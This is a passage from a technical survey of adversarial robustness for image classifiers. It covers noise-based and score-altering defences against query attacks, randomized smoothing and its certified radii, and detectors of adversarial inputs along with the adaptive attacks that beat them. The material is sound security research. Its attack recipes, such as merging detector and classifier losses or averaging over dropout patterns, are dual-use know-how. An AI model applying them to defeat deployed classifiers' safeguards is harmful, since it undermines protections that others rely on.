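The most important missing result is for AutoAttack with knowledge of the defence. Without that knowledge, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 49.8%, lower than the 51.0% left by four attacks with full knowledge. An attacker who knows the defence can reuse the images made by one who doesn't, so robust accuracy is at most 49.8%, and an informed version of AutoAttack would probably lower it further. The gain over adversarial training alone is therefore at most 5.7 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

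The larger gains deserve less weight. On a network without adversarial training, resonance raised accuracy under PGD from 0.03% to 65.38%, but Lao and colleagues report no result for that network against an attacker who knew about the defence. Plain input noise had looked just as good against an unaware attacker, restoring CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 85% in Dziedzic and Krishnan's tests.

Lao and colleagues also count the memory needed for an attack that accounts for their defence as protection, because it rises from 346 MB to 10.6 GB for one ImageNet-sized image. That still fits on the 11 GB graphics card on which they timed their defence. An attacker could also work out the average first and then compute the gradient one shift at a time, which needs far less memory. Attacking random resizing in full had also seemed impractical, but it turned out to be feasible.

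### Why noise troubles a query-only attacker

White-box attackers can average as many gradients as their computers allow. Query-only attackers pay for each draw with a query, and the service may charge for queries, limit them or notice them. What they measure is also small. A score-based attack, which uses the class scores a model returns, typically tries to shrink the gap f between the top score and the runner-up. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual estimate of the gradient:

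$$\hat g=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{f(x+\mu u_j)-f(x)}{\mu}\,u_j$$

The attacker nudges the image by a small step μ in a random direction u, sees how the gap changes, and repeats this m times. Other attacks skip the estimate and try random changes, keeping any that narrow the gap. Both kinds rely on comparing two nearly equal scores.

Random Noise Defense, which Qin, Fan and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds Gaussian noise of size ν to every incoming image. The attacker then compares f(x + μu + νz) with f(x + νz′), where z and z′ are separate noise draws. For small steps the difference is roughly

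$$\mu\,\nabla f\cdot u\;+\;\nu\,\nabla f\cdot(z-z')$$

The first term is the attacker's signal and the second is the defender's noise. The steepness of f affects both equally, so only the ratio of μ to ν matters. The comparison has the right sign about 70% of the time when the step is as large as the noise, 54% when it is a fifth as large, and 91% when it is five times as large.

A larger ν strengthens the defence, but too much noise reduces accuracy on ordinary images. The attacker can respond with a larger μ, though the slope becomes unreliable over long steps. Averaging repeated queries also helps the attacker, but raising 70% to 91% with the same step takes 25 repeats of each query.

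Results from Javeri and colleagues fit this account. They ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 network with noise of 0.01 added to the input, allowing up to 1,000 queries per image. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Attack | How it probes | No defence | Input noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bandit (ℓ2) | Estimates gradients from small steps | 82.7% | 11.6% |
| Bandit (ℓ∞) | Same | 98.0% | 41.5% |
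| Square (ℓ∞) | Tries changes to whole square patches | 99.4% | 80.5% |
| BruSLe | Replaces a few pixels outright | 79.8% | 82.9% |

Noise nearly stopped the first attack but had no effect on the last, and it lowered clean accuracy by one point. The 80.5% and 82.9% results matter more than the 11.6% because a defender cannot choose which attack an adversary uses.

*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) measured the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack, using ImageNet images that the undefended network classified correctly. With noise of 0.01, the network classified 97.4% of them correctly before any attack and 46.4% under a Square Attack of 2,500 queries. Doubling the noise lowered the first figure to 95.8% and raised the second to 53.3%.

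The two papers differ on how much this defence helps. On a related ImageNet network, with the same noise and budget but only 1,000 queries, Javeri and colleagues found that Square Attack succeeded on 83.5% of images, far more than the 53.6% implied by Fu and colleagues' figures. The gap may be due to how successes were counted, since noise can flip a borderline image's label on one query and back on the next.

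### Altered scores and adaptive query attacks

Other defences leave the image alone and change the scores the model returns, but keep the top label the same, so clean accuracy doesn't change. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), which Chen, Huang and colleagues proposed in 2022, changes the reported gap between the top two scores so that it widens over stretches where the true gap narrows. On those stretches, an attacker who tries to narrow the reported gap moves the image away from misclassification.

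AAA's first version, AAA-linear, sloped the wrong way everywhere except at the jumps between stretches, so an attacker could do the opposite of what the scores indicated. A second version, AAA-sine, mixed rising and falling stretches to prevent this. Fu and colleagues beat it with a small change to Square Attack. Their version minimizes the gap until progress stops, then maximizes it until progress stops again, and keeps alternating. On one network, this cut AAA-sine's accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

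Their own proposal, Dashed Line Defense, divides the true gap into intervals and cuts each interval into narrow bands. The reported gap rises with the true gap in half of the bands and falls in the other half. The attacker cannot tell which kind of band a reply came from, so neither minimizing nor maximizing the reported gap is reliable. They tested it against four tactics on another network, and the table shows the accuracy left under attack.

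| Tactic added to Square Attack | No defence | Input noise (0.02) | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accept some worse steps | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Accept worse steps, less often over time | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

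Fu and colleagues judge each defence by its lowest figure, which puts Dashed Line first at 60.9%. But the tactic that produced this figure is weak even against an undefended network, which it leaves at 58.1%, compared with 1.6% under the ordinary attack. It wastes most of its queries whatever the defence, so the 60.9% may be due more to the weak tactic than to Dashed Line. None of the four tactics averages out noise by repeating queries, which is the obvious adaptive attack on Random Noise Defense.

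The paper also proves that the ordinary attack has an exponentially small chance of success against a randomized version of Dashed Line, even with unlimited queries. The proof assumes that each step changes the scores only slightly. Square Attack still succeeded on more than a quarter of the images, so its steps were probably too large for the guarantee to offer much protection.

Gradient Confusion Defense, which Javeri and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses the network's own gradients to alter the probabilities it returns. For each query, it looks for probabilities that keep the top label, stay close to the original ones, and imply a gradient pointing as far as possible from the real one. The method has no randomness for an attacker to average away. On CIFAR-10 it cut Square Attack's success to 30.7% and BruSLe's to 38.6%, well below the figures for input noise. But it makes the scores less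 trustworthy. On ImageNet the probabilities moved by 0.58 in total on average, out of a maximum of 2, against 0.11 for input noise.

Its adaptive tests have a similar gap. Javeri and colleagues added two techniques to Square Attack on an ImageNet network: averaging, and a method called Pendulum from earlier work. Neither helped. The attack succeeded on 24.0% of images with averaging and 30.1% with Pendulum, compared with 33.8% for the ordinary attack on the same network. Averaging is also an odd choice against a defence without randomness. The exposed gradient also remains largely useful to an attacker. In a trace of ten CIFAR-10 images, it was 25 to 28 degrees off the undefended direction on average, and a small step 28 degrees off still makes 88% of the progress of an equal step in the right direction.

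These score-altering defences don't change the model's labels, so every adversarial example is still misclassified. They have no effect on attackers who use only the labels or who build their images on another model. Fu and colleagues acknowledge this for label-only attacks on Dashed Line. Noise inside the network does hinder label-only attacks, because it makes the labels vary. When Dziedzic and Krishnan ran such an attack on Random Self-Ensemble, only about 20% of its starting images were still misclassified at the next step, and the attack failed even after they repaired the starting images. They note that testing each direction several times would partly solve this problem for the attacker, but the attack already needs many queries and would then need a few times more.

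## Randomized smoothing, a noise defence with a proof

Random Self-Ensemble adds Gaussian noise inside a network, runs the network several times and combines the answers. Randomized smoothing does much the same with noise on the input, but it comes with a proof that no change shorter than a stated distance can alter the answer. The proof holds for any search method, so EOT, BPDA and unlimited computing time don't help an attacker within that distance.

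### A guarantee borrowed from privacy

The first version came from differential privacy, a method for releasing statistics about a database without exposing any one person's record. A randomized computation A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

$$P(A(d)\in S)\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,P(A(d')\in S)+\delta$$

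Here ε measures privacy, not the perturbation budget. When ε and δ are small, changing one record barely changes the probability of any output. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records, and replaced "differ in one record" with a distance such as ℓ2. If a classifier's scores are private in this sense, a small change to the pixels barely moves their averages, so it cannot change the top class when that class leads by a clear margin.

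Their defence, PixelDP, adds Laplace or Gaussian noise to the image or to the output of an early layer. The strength of the noise is proportional to the size of attack it has to withstand, and to how much the layers before it could amplify a change. PixelDP then averages the scores over many runs, and the top label is safe if its average score is greater than

$$e^{2\varepsilon}\times(\text{runner-up's average score})+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

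The exponent is 2ε because an attack could lower the winner's score and raise the runner-up's at the same time. With ε = 0.5, δ = 0.05 and a runner-up at 0.10, the winner needs a score above about 0.40. PixelDP was the first defence with a guarantee that worked on ImageNet, but the distances it guaranteed were much smaller than they needed to be.

### The certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, dropped the privacy argument and found the exact distance. They start from any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ disturbs every value in the image:

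$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose f returns the top label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then g gives the same label for every altered image whose ℓ2 distance from the original is less than the certified radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.99 becomes 2.33. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. For the same votes, PixelDP's condition guarantees a radius of only about 0.28.

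The noise turns one image into a cloud of nearby images that all vote, and an attacker can only move the whole cloud. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap and most of the votes stay the same. To find out how many votes a move could cost, Cohen and colleagues worked out the worst possible base classifier. Its decision boundary is a flat wall at right angles to the attacker's move, so the cloud heads straight for it. After a move of length ℓ, the top label's share of the vote is

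$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\ell/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, the wall is 2.33 standard deviations from the image, a distance of 1.16. Moving the image by 0.5 leaves the top label with at least 91% of the vote, and moving it by 1.0 leaves at least 63%. The label's share can't fall to half until the move reaches 1.16.

Since the base classifier might have such a wall, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone. The theorem also assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or design. Other proof methods available in 2019 had to follow the calculation through the network's layers, and none had worked on ImageNet.

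### Voting and abstaining

No one can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the candidate's votes.
3. Use the count to find a value that the true p_A exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If this value is above 0.5, return the label with a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the value for p_A. Otherwise abstain.

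The formula in step 4 is shorter because it uses the conservative assumption that all the remaining votes go to a single rival. The procedure still has up to a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large.

A defender who wants only a label can use far fewer copies. This version abstains when the two leading labels are too close for a statistical test to separate them. If 100 copies split between two labels and the permitted error is 0.1%, the leading label needs at least 67 votes. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, the classifier abstained on 12% of unaltered images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

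Abstention keeps a close vote from producing a wrong label by chance, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can force the classifier to abstain. The certificate rules out a changed label but not an abstention. In the worked example, an attack of length 1.0 is inside the certified radius but could cut the top label's share to 63%. With 100 copies, the classifier would then abstain about three times in four, while with 1,000 it would nearly always return the right label.

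### Certified accuracy from 2018 to 2025

Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that radius, apart from a small sampling error.

On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues certified 61% of images at a radius of 0.25, 43% at 0.5 and 22% at 1.0. PixelDP, an earlier method, had certified 22% at 0.25 and 2% at 0.5. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at 0.5, compared with 16% for PixelDP.

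The base classifier has to recognize very noisy pictures, because the noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy falls sharply without this training. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead trained a separate denoiser to clean each noisy copy before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The proof still applies, because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. At first the results were poor, with 33% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5.

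Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as a much better denoiser. Such a model generates images by removing Gaussian noise, the kind that smoothing adds. They set it to the noise level that matches σ, ran it for a single step and passed the result to a standard classifier, without retraining either model. Running all the usual steps gave lower accuracy, perhaps because each step adds new noise and loses information about the original. Certified accuracy at 0.5 rose from a previous best of 57% to 71.1%. Some of that gain probably came from larger models and extra training data, which the earlier methods did not use.

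Unlike ordinary diffusion purification, this method uses a vote and has a proof. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) attributes purification's measured robustness partly to randomness that misleads gradient attacks. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) returns to differential privacy to certify multi-step denoising.

Two other methods from 2025 changed the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser misestimates the noise, so its output differs from the images the classifier was trained on. They used a PGD-like search to find the most harmful noise and trained the classifier on the results. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained a single network to replace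 both the denoiser and the classifier. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PixelDP (2018) | 16% | – | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Denoised Smoothing (2020) | 33% | 14% | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Lei and colleagues (2025) | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
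| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row has the highest figures, but it is based on only 100 test images. The 74% could be off by about nine points either way, so it is not clearly better than the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images. The improvement at larger radii is more convincing. Lei and colleagues report beating the 2022 method at every radius, but the version of it they tested used a smaller classifier and scored 61.0% at radius 0.5.

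Progress on CIFAR-10 has also been faster at larger radii. At 0.5, the 2022 method with a fine-tuned classifier still has the best of these results, 65.5%. At 1.0, Hedayatnia and colleagues reached 46.6%, more than double the 2019 figure.

### Why attacks have not broken it

Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, count noise-based smoothing among the few defence families that "have stood the test of time". It uses the same kind of noise as Random Self-Ensemble, but Cohen and colleagues proved a theorem about it that covers every change to the input up to a stated ℓ2 length. Refuting that theorem would require finding a mistake in the proof or the code, whereas the case for random pruning and random resizing rested on failed attacks.

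The theorem guarantees only that the label stays the same within the certified radius. The label may still be wrong, and an attack that succeeds with a larger perturbation doesn't contradict the theorem.

The vote also needs a set of possible answers small enough for one to win a majority. When Olivier and Raj tried smoothing on speech recognition, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically produced 100 different transcriptions. They voted word by word instead and tested this with adaptive attacks that used EOT with 16 draws. Attackers needed changes ten times larger to get even part of their chosen sentence transcribed, but this is an experimental result without a certificate.

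### The price in accuracy and computing time

More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to recognize. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used gets 88.6% of ordinary images right. With smoothing, its accuracy on those images fell to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.0.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, tried to ease this trade-off by choosing the noise level separately for each image. An attacker might interfere with that choice, so they also smooth the network that makes it, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. They checked their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language. On ImageNet the method certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 48.0% at 1.0. Those figures are 4.8 and 7 points higher than the previous way of varying the noise achieved, but lower than the 64.4% and 52.4%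 achieved with a fixed σ of 0.5. At a radius of 2.0, the method certified 17.0% of images and the fixed level none. A defender who knows which radius matters is therefore better off choosing one noise level for it.

The fixed noise level scored zero at a radius of 2.0 because the number of copies limits the radius that can be certified. With σ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 0.75 with 100 copies, 1.60 with 10,000 and 1.91 with 100,000. In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds, while labelling it from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. By 2025, Lei and colleagues could certify a picture in six seconds with 10,000 copies and a smaller version of their network, which scored 62.6% at a radius of 0.5.

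Several methods from 2026 cut the number of runs by giving up part of the original guarantee or by estimating the vote indirectly:

- Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of the sampling with a cheap test, calibrated on other images. At a radius of 0.14 on ImageNet it needed 51 runs per image instead of 2,000, and approved 56% of images, while full smoothing certified 70%. The guarantee is only an average: attacks can change the label and still get approval on at most 5% of inputs, but those inputs could all belong to one class.
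- *RRISE* (2026) trains a second network to predict the vote from a single run, then adjusts the prediction downwards to be cautious.
- Lin and colleagues treat the network's response to noise as linear, which made certification up to 494 times faster on small devices. They report higher certified accuracy than ordinary smoothing and argue that their certificates are valid. However, their confidence interval covers only the luck of the sampling, not errors in the linear approximation, so their figures are not comparable with those in the table.

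1-Lipschitz networks can be certified without sampling. Their output never changes by more than the input does, so a single run gives a definite radius. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' comparison, an earlier method with a single-run guarantee had 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14, while smoothing had 56.1% on a slightly different network. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) have since scaled 1-Lipschitz networks to between one and two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*, and report ImageNet gains of up to 8% over earlier networks of this type at a radius of 1.

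### What an ℓ2 radius leaves uncovered

An ℓ2 radius protects well against large changes to a few pixels and poorly against small changes to all of them. According to Cohen and colleagues, a radius of 1.0 covers a change of 255 levels to one pixel, 25 levels to each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels to each of 1,000.

If an attacker changes all d values in an image by the same amount ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√d. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. A certified radius of 0.5 therefore covers changes to every value of at most

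$$\frac{0.5}{388}\approx 0.0013,\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.0013\times255\approx 0.33\text{ levels}$$

That is about a third of one grey level, less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. The largest radius in the table, 3.0, corresponds to only about two levels.

Covering the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, 4/255, would require a radius of about 6.1. To certify that radius with 100,000 noisy copies, σ would have to be at least 1.6 even if the vote were unanimous, which is more than the whole range from black to white. On CIFAR-10, the usual budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of test images at a radius of 1.75. RobustBench's small provably trained network has guarantees for 32.24% at the 8/255 ℓ∞ budget, but it is much less accurate on clean images.

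Higher resolution leaves the protection per pixel about the same. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images stay recognizable under stronger noise, so σ and the radius can grow with the width of the image, but √d grows with the width too. A cleverer proof cannot improve this either if it uses only the vote shares, because Cohen and colleagues showed that, for Gaussian smoothing, the changes that can be proven harmless from vote shares alone form exactly an ℓ2 ball.

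Many real changes fall far outside any of these radii. A 50-by-50-pixel sticker that changes every value it covers by half the range produces an ℓ2 change of about 43. Moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel can also produce a large ℓ2 change, as Liu and Wei note, although the picture looks the same to a person. The classifier may still get such images right, but the certificate doesn't cover them.

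## Detectors that reject suspicious inputs

A detector defends a classifier by checking each input for signs of tampering and withholding the label if it finds any. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, abstains when its vote is too close. In 2017, detecting altered images looked easier than labelling them correctly, but a later proof links the two tasks closely.

A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it rejects, and its false alarm rate is the share of unaltered inputs it rejects. The detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a detector that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. When attacks are rare, even a detector with good rates can reject more unaltered inputs than adversarial ones. If one input in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector with 99% detection and 1% false alarms rejects about ten unaltered inputs for each attack it catches.

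### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three attackers:

- The unaware attacker targets the classifier and does not know that there is a detector.
- The partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its weights or exact training data. This attacker transfers attacks from a copy trained on other data.
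- The fully informed attacker is a white-box attacker, with the weights of both the classifier and the detector.

Any useful detector should stop an attacker who doesn't know it is there, but six of the ten were much worse at this than people had believed. A fully informed attacker beat all ten. By Carlini and Wagner's count, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

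All the attacks aimed for a chosen wrong class t and used the Carlini-Wagner method, which looks for the smallest change that works:

$$\min_{x'}\;\|x'-x\|_2^2+c\cdot\ell(x'),\qquad \ell(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

Z stands for the network's raw scores, before it turns them into probabilities. The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and the attack finds it by trial. When κ is zero, the image barely crosses into the wrong class. A larger κ gives a high-confidence adversarial example, in which the wrong class leads by a wide margin.

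This attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an input, so a defence is measured by the average ℓ2 size of the change, or distortion, that the attacker needs to succeed. On MNIST, the attacker needed an average distortion of 2.05 against an undefended network, equivalent to changing every pixel by 7% of the range from black to white.

| Detector | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker |
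| --- | --- | --- |
| **Second network or extra class** | | |
| Extra class in the classifier | 98.5% caught on MNIST | Distortion 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the image | 98% caught on MNIST | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Separate network that reads inner layers | 81% caught, 28% false alarms (CIFAR-10) | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| **Principal components** | | |
| Unusual weight on late components | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Beaten by changing early components only |
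| Classifier that uses early components only | – | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Components of inner layers | 62% caught, 37% false alarms (MNIST) | – |
| **Statistical tests** | | |
| Comparison of whole sets of images | No detection | – |
| Density of similar training images | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 → 3.81 on MNIST |
| **Randomization or blurring** | | |
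| Dropout uncertainty | 75% caught on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | 2.05 → 3.68 on MNIST, about five times larger on CIFAR-10 |
| Blurring before classification | Undoes 80% of low-confidence examples | No increase |

Where the last column has a dash, the detector had already failed against the unaware attacker.

Many of the original tests had used weak attacks. Two common ones were the one-step gradient attack behind the panda image and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few chosen pixels. The network that reads inner layers caught 99% of examples from these two attacks. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 81% and also rejected more than a quarter of clean images.

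Other detectors relied on a quirk of MNIST. Principal component analysis represents an image as a mix of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along each one. Adversarial digits put unusual weight on the last patterns, which looked like a general property of adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner traced it to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly black in MNIST. The last 74 patterns therefore account for almost none of the normal variation, and any attack that changes the border stands out. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

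How well the statistical tests worked depended on the attack. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) could reliably tell a set of 50 digits altered by a one-step attack from a set of normal digits, but they needed sets of 100 for JSMA. With Carlini-Wagner examples, they used the same test and found no difference in sets of 100 digits, or even in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

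The density test measures how close an image lies to training images of its predicted class, using the values in the network's last hidden layer. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) reported that 92.4% of adversarial CIFAR-10 images had a lower density than their originals, under a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that changes few pixels. Carlini and Wagner used the ℓ2 version, and 80% of their adversarial images had a higher density than the originals, so they looked more typical by this measure.

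### An extra class for adversarial examples

Grosse and colleagues' other detector is part of the classifier:

1. Train an ordinary classifier with N classes.
2. Make adversarial examples from its training images.
3. Give them all a new label, N + 1.
4. Train a new network on both sets, with two normal images for every adversarial one.

On MNIST this lowered clean accuracy from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, with false alarms on about 0.5% of clean images. When Grosse and colleagues attacked the new network directly, it caught at least 99.7% of one-step examples and 84% of JSMA examples, having seen both kinds in training. A network that had seen only one-step examples generalized poorly to JSMA, catching just 9.63% of those examples and misclassifying the rest.

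To give the detector a better chance, Carlini and Wagner trained it on examples from their own attack. It then caught 98.5% of new examples from an attacker who didn't know about it and labelled half of the rest correctly, so fewer than one attack in 100 succeeded. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector succeeded every time, and the average distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

This attacker did not need a new method, because the loss above compares the target class with the highest-scoring other class, and the extra class is one of the others. If "adversarial" becomes the highest-scoring of these, the attack lowers its score just as it would for "7" or "9". The training examples had all been generated against the old network, so nothing had steered the attack away from images that the new network would recognize as adversarial.

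Keeping the weights secret hardly helped. Carlini and Wagner split the training data between attacker and defender, and the partly informed attacker fooled the defender's network 98% of the time with or without the extra class, at distortions of 5.3 and 5.1 respectively. On CIFAR-10 the detector was impractical even against an attacker unaware of it, since catching 70% of attacks meant rejecting 40% of clean images. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that optimization-based attacks defeat their approach, though these attacks take more computation.

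### Merging the classifier and the detector

When the detector is a separate network, the attacker has two models to fool at once. Carlini and Wagner merged them into one function with N + 1 classes. Z_F stands for the classifier's scores and Z_D for the detector's score, which is above zero when the detector rejects the image:

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_F(x)_i & i\le N\\[2pt] \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i=N+1\end{cases}$$

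Suppose the classifier's highest score is 8, for "cat":

- If Z_D is 0.5, the extra class scores 1.5 × 8 = 12, which beats 8, so G rejects the image.
- If Z_D is −0.5, the extra class scores 0.5 × 8 = 4, so G returns "cat".

An image that G labels "cat" therefore fools both models, and the attacker can run the ordinary attack on G as if it were a single network. This construction only works when the highest score is positive. If the highest score were −2 and Z_D were 0.5, the extra class would score −3, and G would accept an image that the detector rejects. An attacker can catch such cases by checking the finished image against the real detector.

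Carlini and Wagner chose this formula because it keeps the extra score on the same scale as the others. If one part of the loss varied by several orders of magnitude, no single value of c would work throughout the search. Against the separate network that takes the image as input, the merged attack succeeded every time on MNIST, with a distortion of 2.31. On CIFAR-10, the network raised the distortion by less than 5%.

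### Rejecting an input because the model is unsure

Feinman and colleagues also proposed dropout uncertainty, which was the hardest of the ten detectors to beat. They assumed that an attack pushes an image away from the region where natural images lie. If the altered image is far from real images of its new class, the density test should detect it. If it is close to them but also near the boundary between two classes, its density may look normal, so the detector also needs to measure the network's uncertainty.

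Dropout provides one. Networks normally drop random neurons only during training, but Feinman and colleagues left dropout on, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the answers varied. If p_t is the list of class probabilities from run t, and T is the number of runs, the uncertainty is

$$U(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|p_t\|^2-\Big\|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Big\|^2$$

U is the variance of each class's probability across runs, summed over the classes. The detector rejects the image if U is above a threshold τ, which Carlini and Wagner set at 0.02 on MNIST. With two classes, if half the runs give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the other half give 0.85 and 0.15, U is 0.005 and the image passes. If half the runs give 0.9 and 0.1 and the other half give the reverse, U is 0.32 and the detector rejects the image.

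Feinman and colleagues combined uncertainty and density in one detector and reported an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%.

Their results also show that uncertainty alone can miss adversarial images. They ran one iterative attack in two ways on CIFAR-10. When it stopped as soon as the label changed, 83.4% of the adversarial images had higher uncertainty than their originals. When it continued well past that point, only 4.0% did. An attacker could therefore push the network's uncertainty below its level for the original image just by running the attack longer. The density test still flagged those images, but it later failed on CIFAR-10 against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

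A detector based on dropout uncertainty caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker used the Carlini-Wagner attack without knowing about the detector. Most of the other detectors did worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack failed. They replaced the detector's score in the merged function with U − τ, and the defence still caught 60% of the examples. No value of c worked well because U comes from probabilities, which can change by orders of magnitude while the raw scores barely change. If they had stopped there, they would have reported that dropout stops most fully informed attackers.

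Their second attack did not include U in its loss. They sampled several dropout patterns, treated each as a fixed network, and minimized the sum of the ordinary losses over all of them. If all of these networks assign an image to the target class, networks with new dropout patterns probably will too, which keeps U small. The attack applies the same principle as EOT's averaging over random draws, and it succeeded 98% of the time.

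The attack did need larger changes to the images. Distortion on MNIST rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold to 1.1, or roughly five colour levels per value, and the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and called randomization the most promising direction.

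Dropout might have received a modest score by later standards. The attacks' average ℓ2 change of 1.1 is more than twice the budget of 0.5 that is now common on CIFAR-10, so many of them would count as failures. However, they all aimed for a particular wrong class, and an attacker who accepts any wrong class usually needs a smaller change.

Keeping the network secret from attackers gave dropout detection little extra protection. On MNIST, 90% of the adversarial examples built on one network also fooled a second network trained on different data. Raising the distortion to 4.23 increased this to 98%.

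### Several detectors at once

*Adversarial Example Defenses*, by He, Wei and colleagues, tested whether combining detectors would catch images that slip past one of them. The combined defence used three of the ten detectors on CIFAR-10, the two separate networks and the density test, and rejected an image if any of the three did. The attack used the merged function, with the highest of the three detector scores as Z_D. The distortion rose from 0.11 on the undefended network to 0.18, still too small to see.

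Some examples built to beat one detector also beat the others. Of the examples built to beat the network that reads inner layers, 92% also passed the density test and 51% passed the network that reads the image. Examples built to beat the density test, the weakest of the three, passed the other two only about a fifth of the time.

He et al. also defeated feature squeezing, whose parts its designers had chosen to complement each other. It compares the network's predictions for the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and rejects the image if they differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% accuracy in telling adversarial images from normal ones when attackers used one-step attacks and JSMA and did not know about the defence. The adaptive attack succeeded on every image tried. On CIFAR-10, its average distortion was 0.601, compared with 0.214 for the undefended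 network. These tests started from only 100 images per dataset, but because the attack never failed, a larger sample would be unlikely to show that the defence works.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

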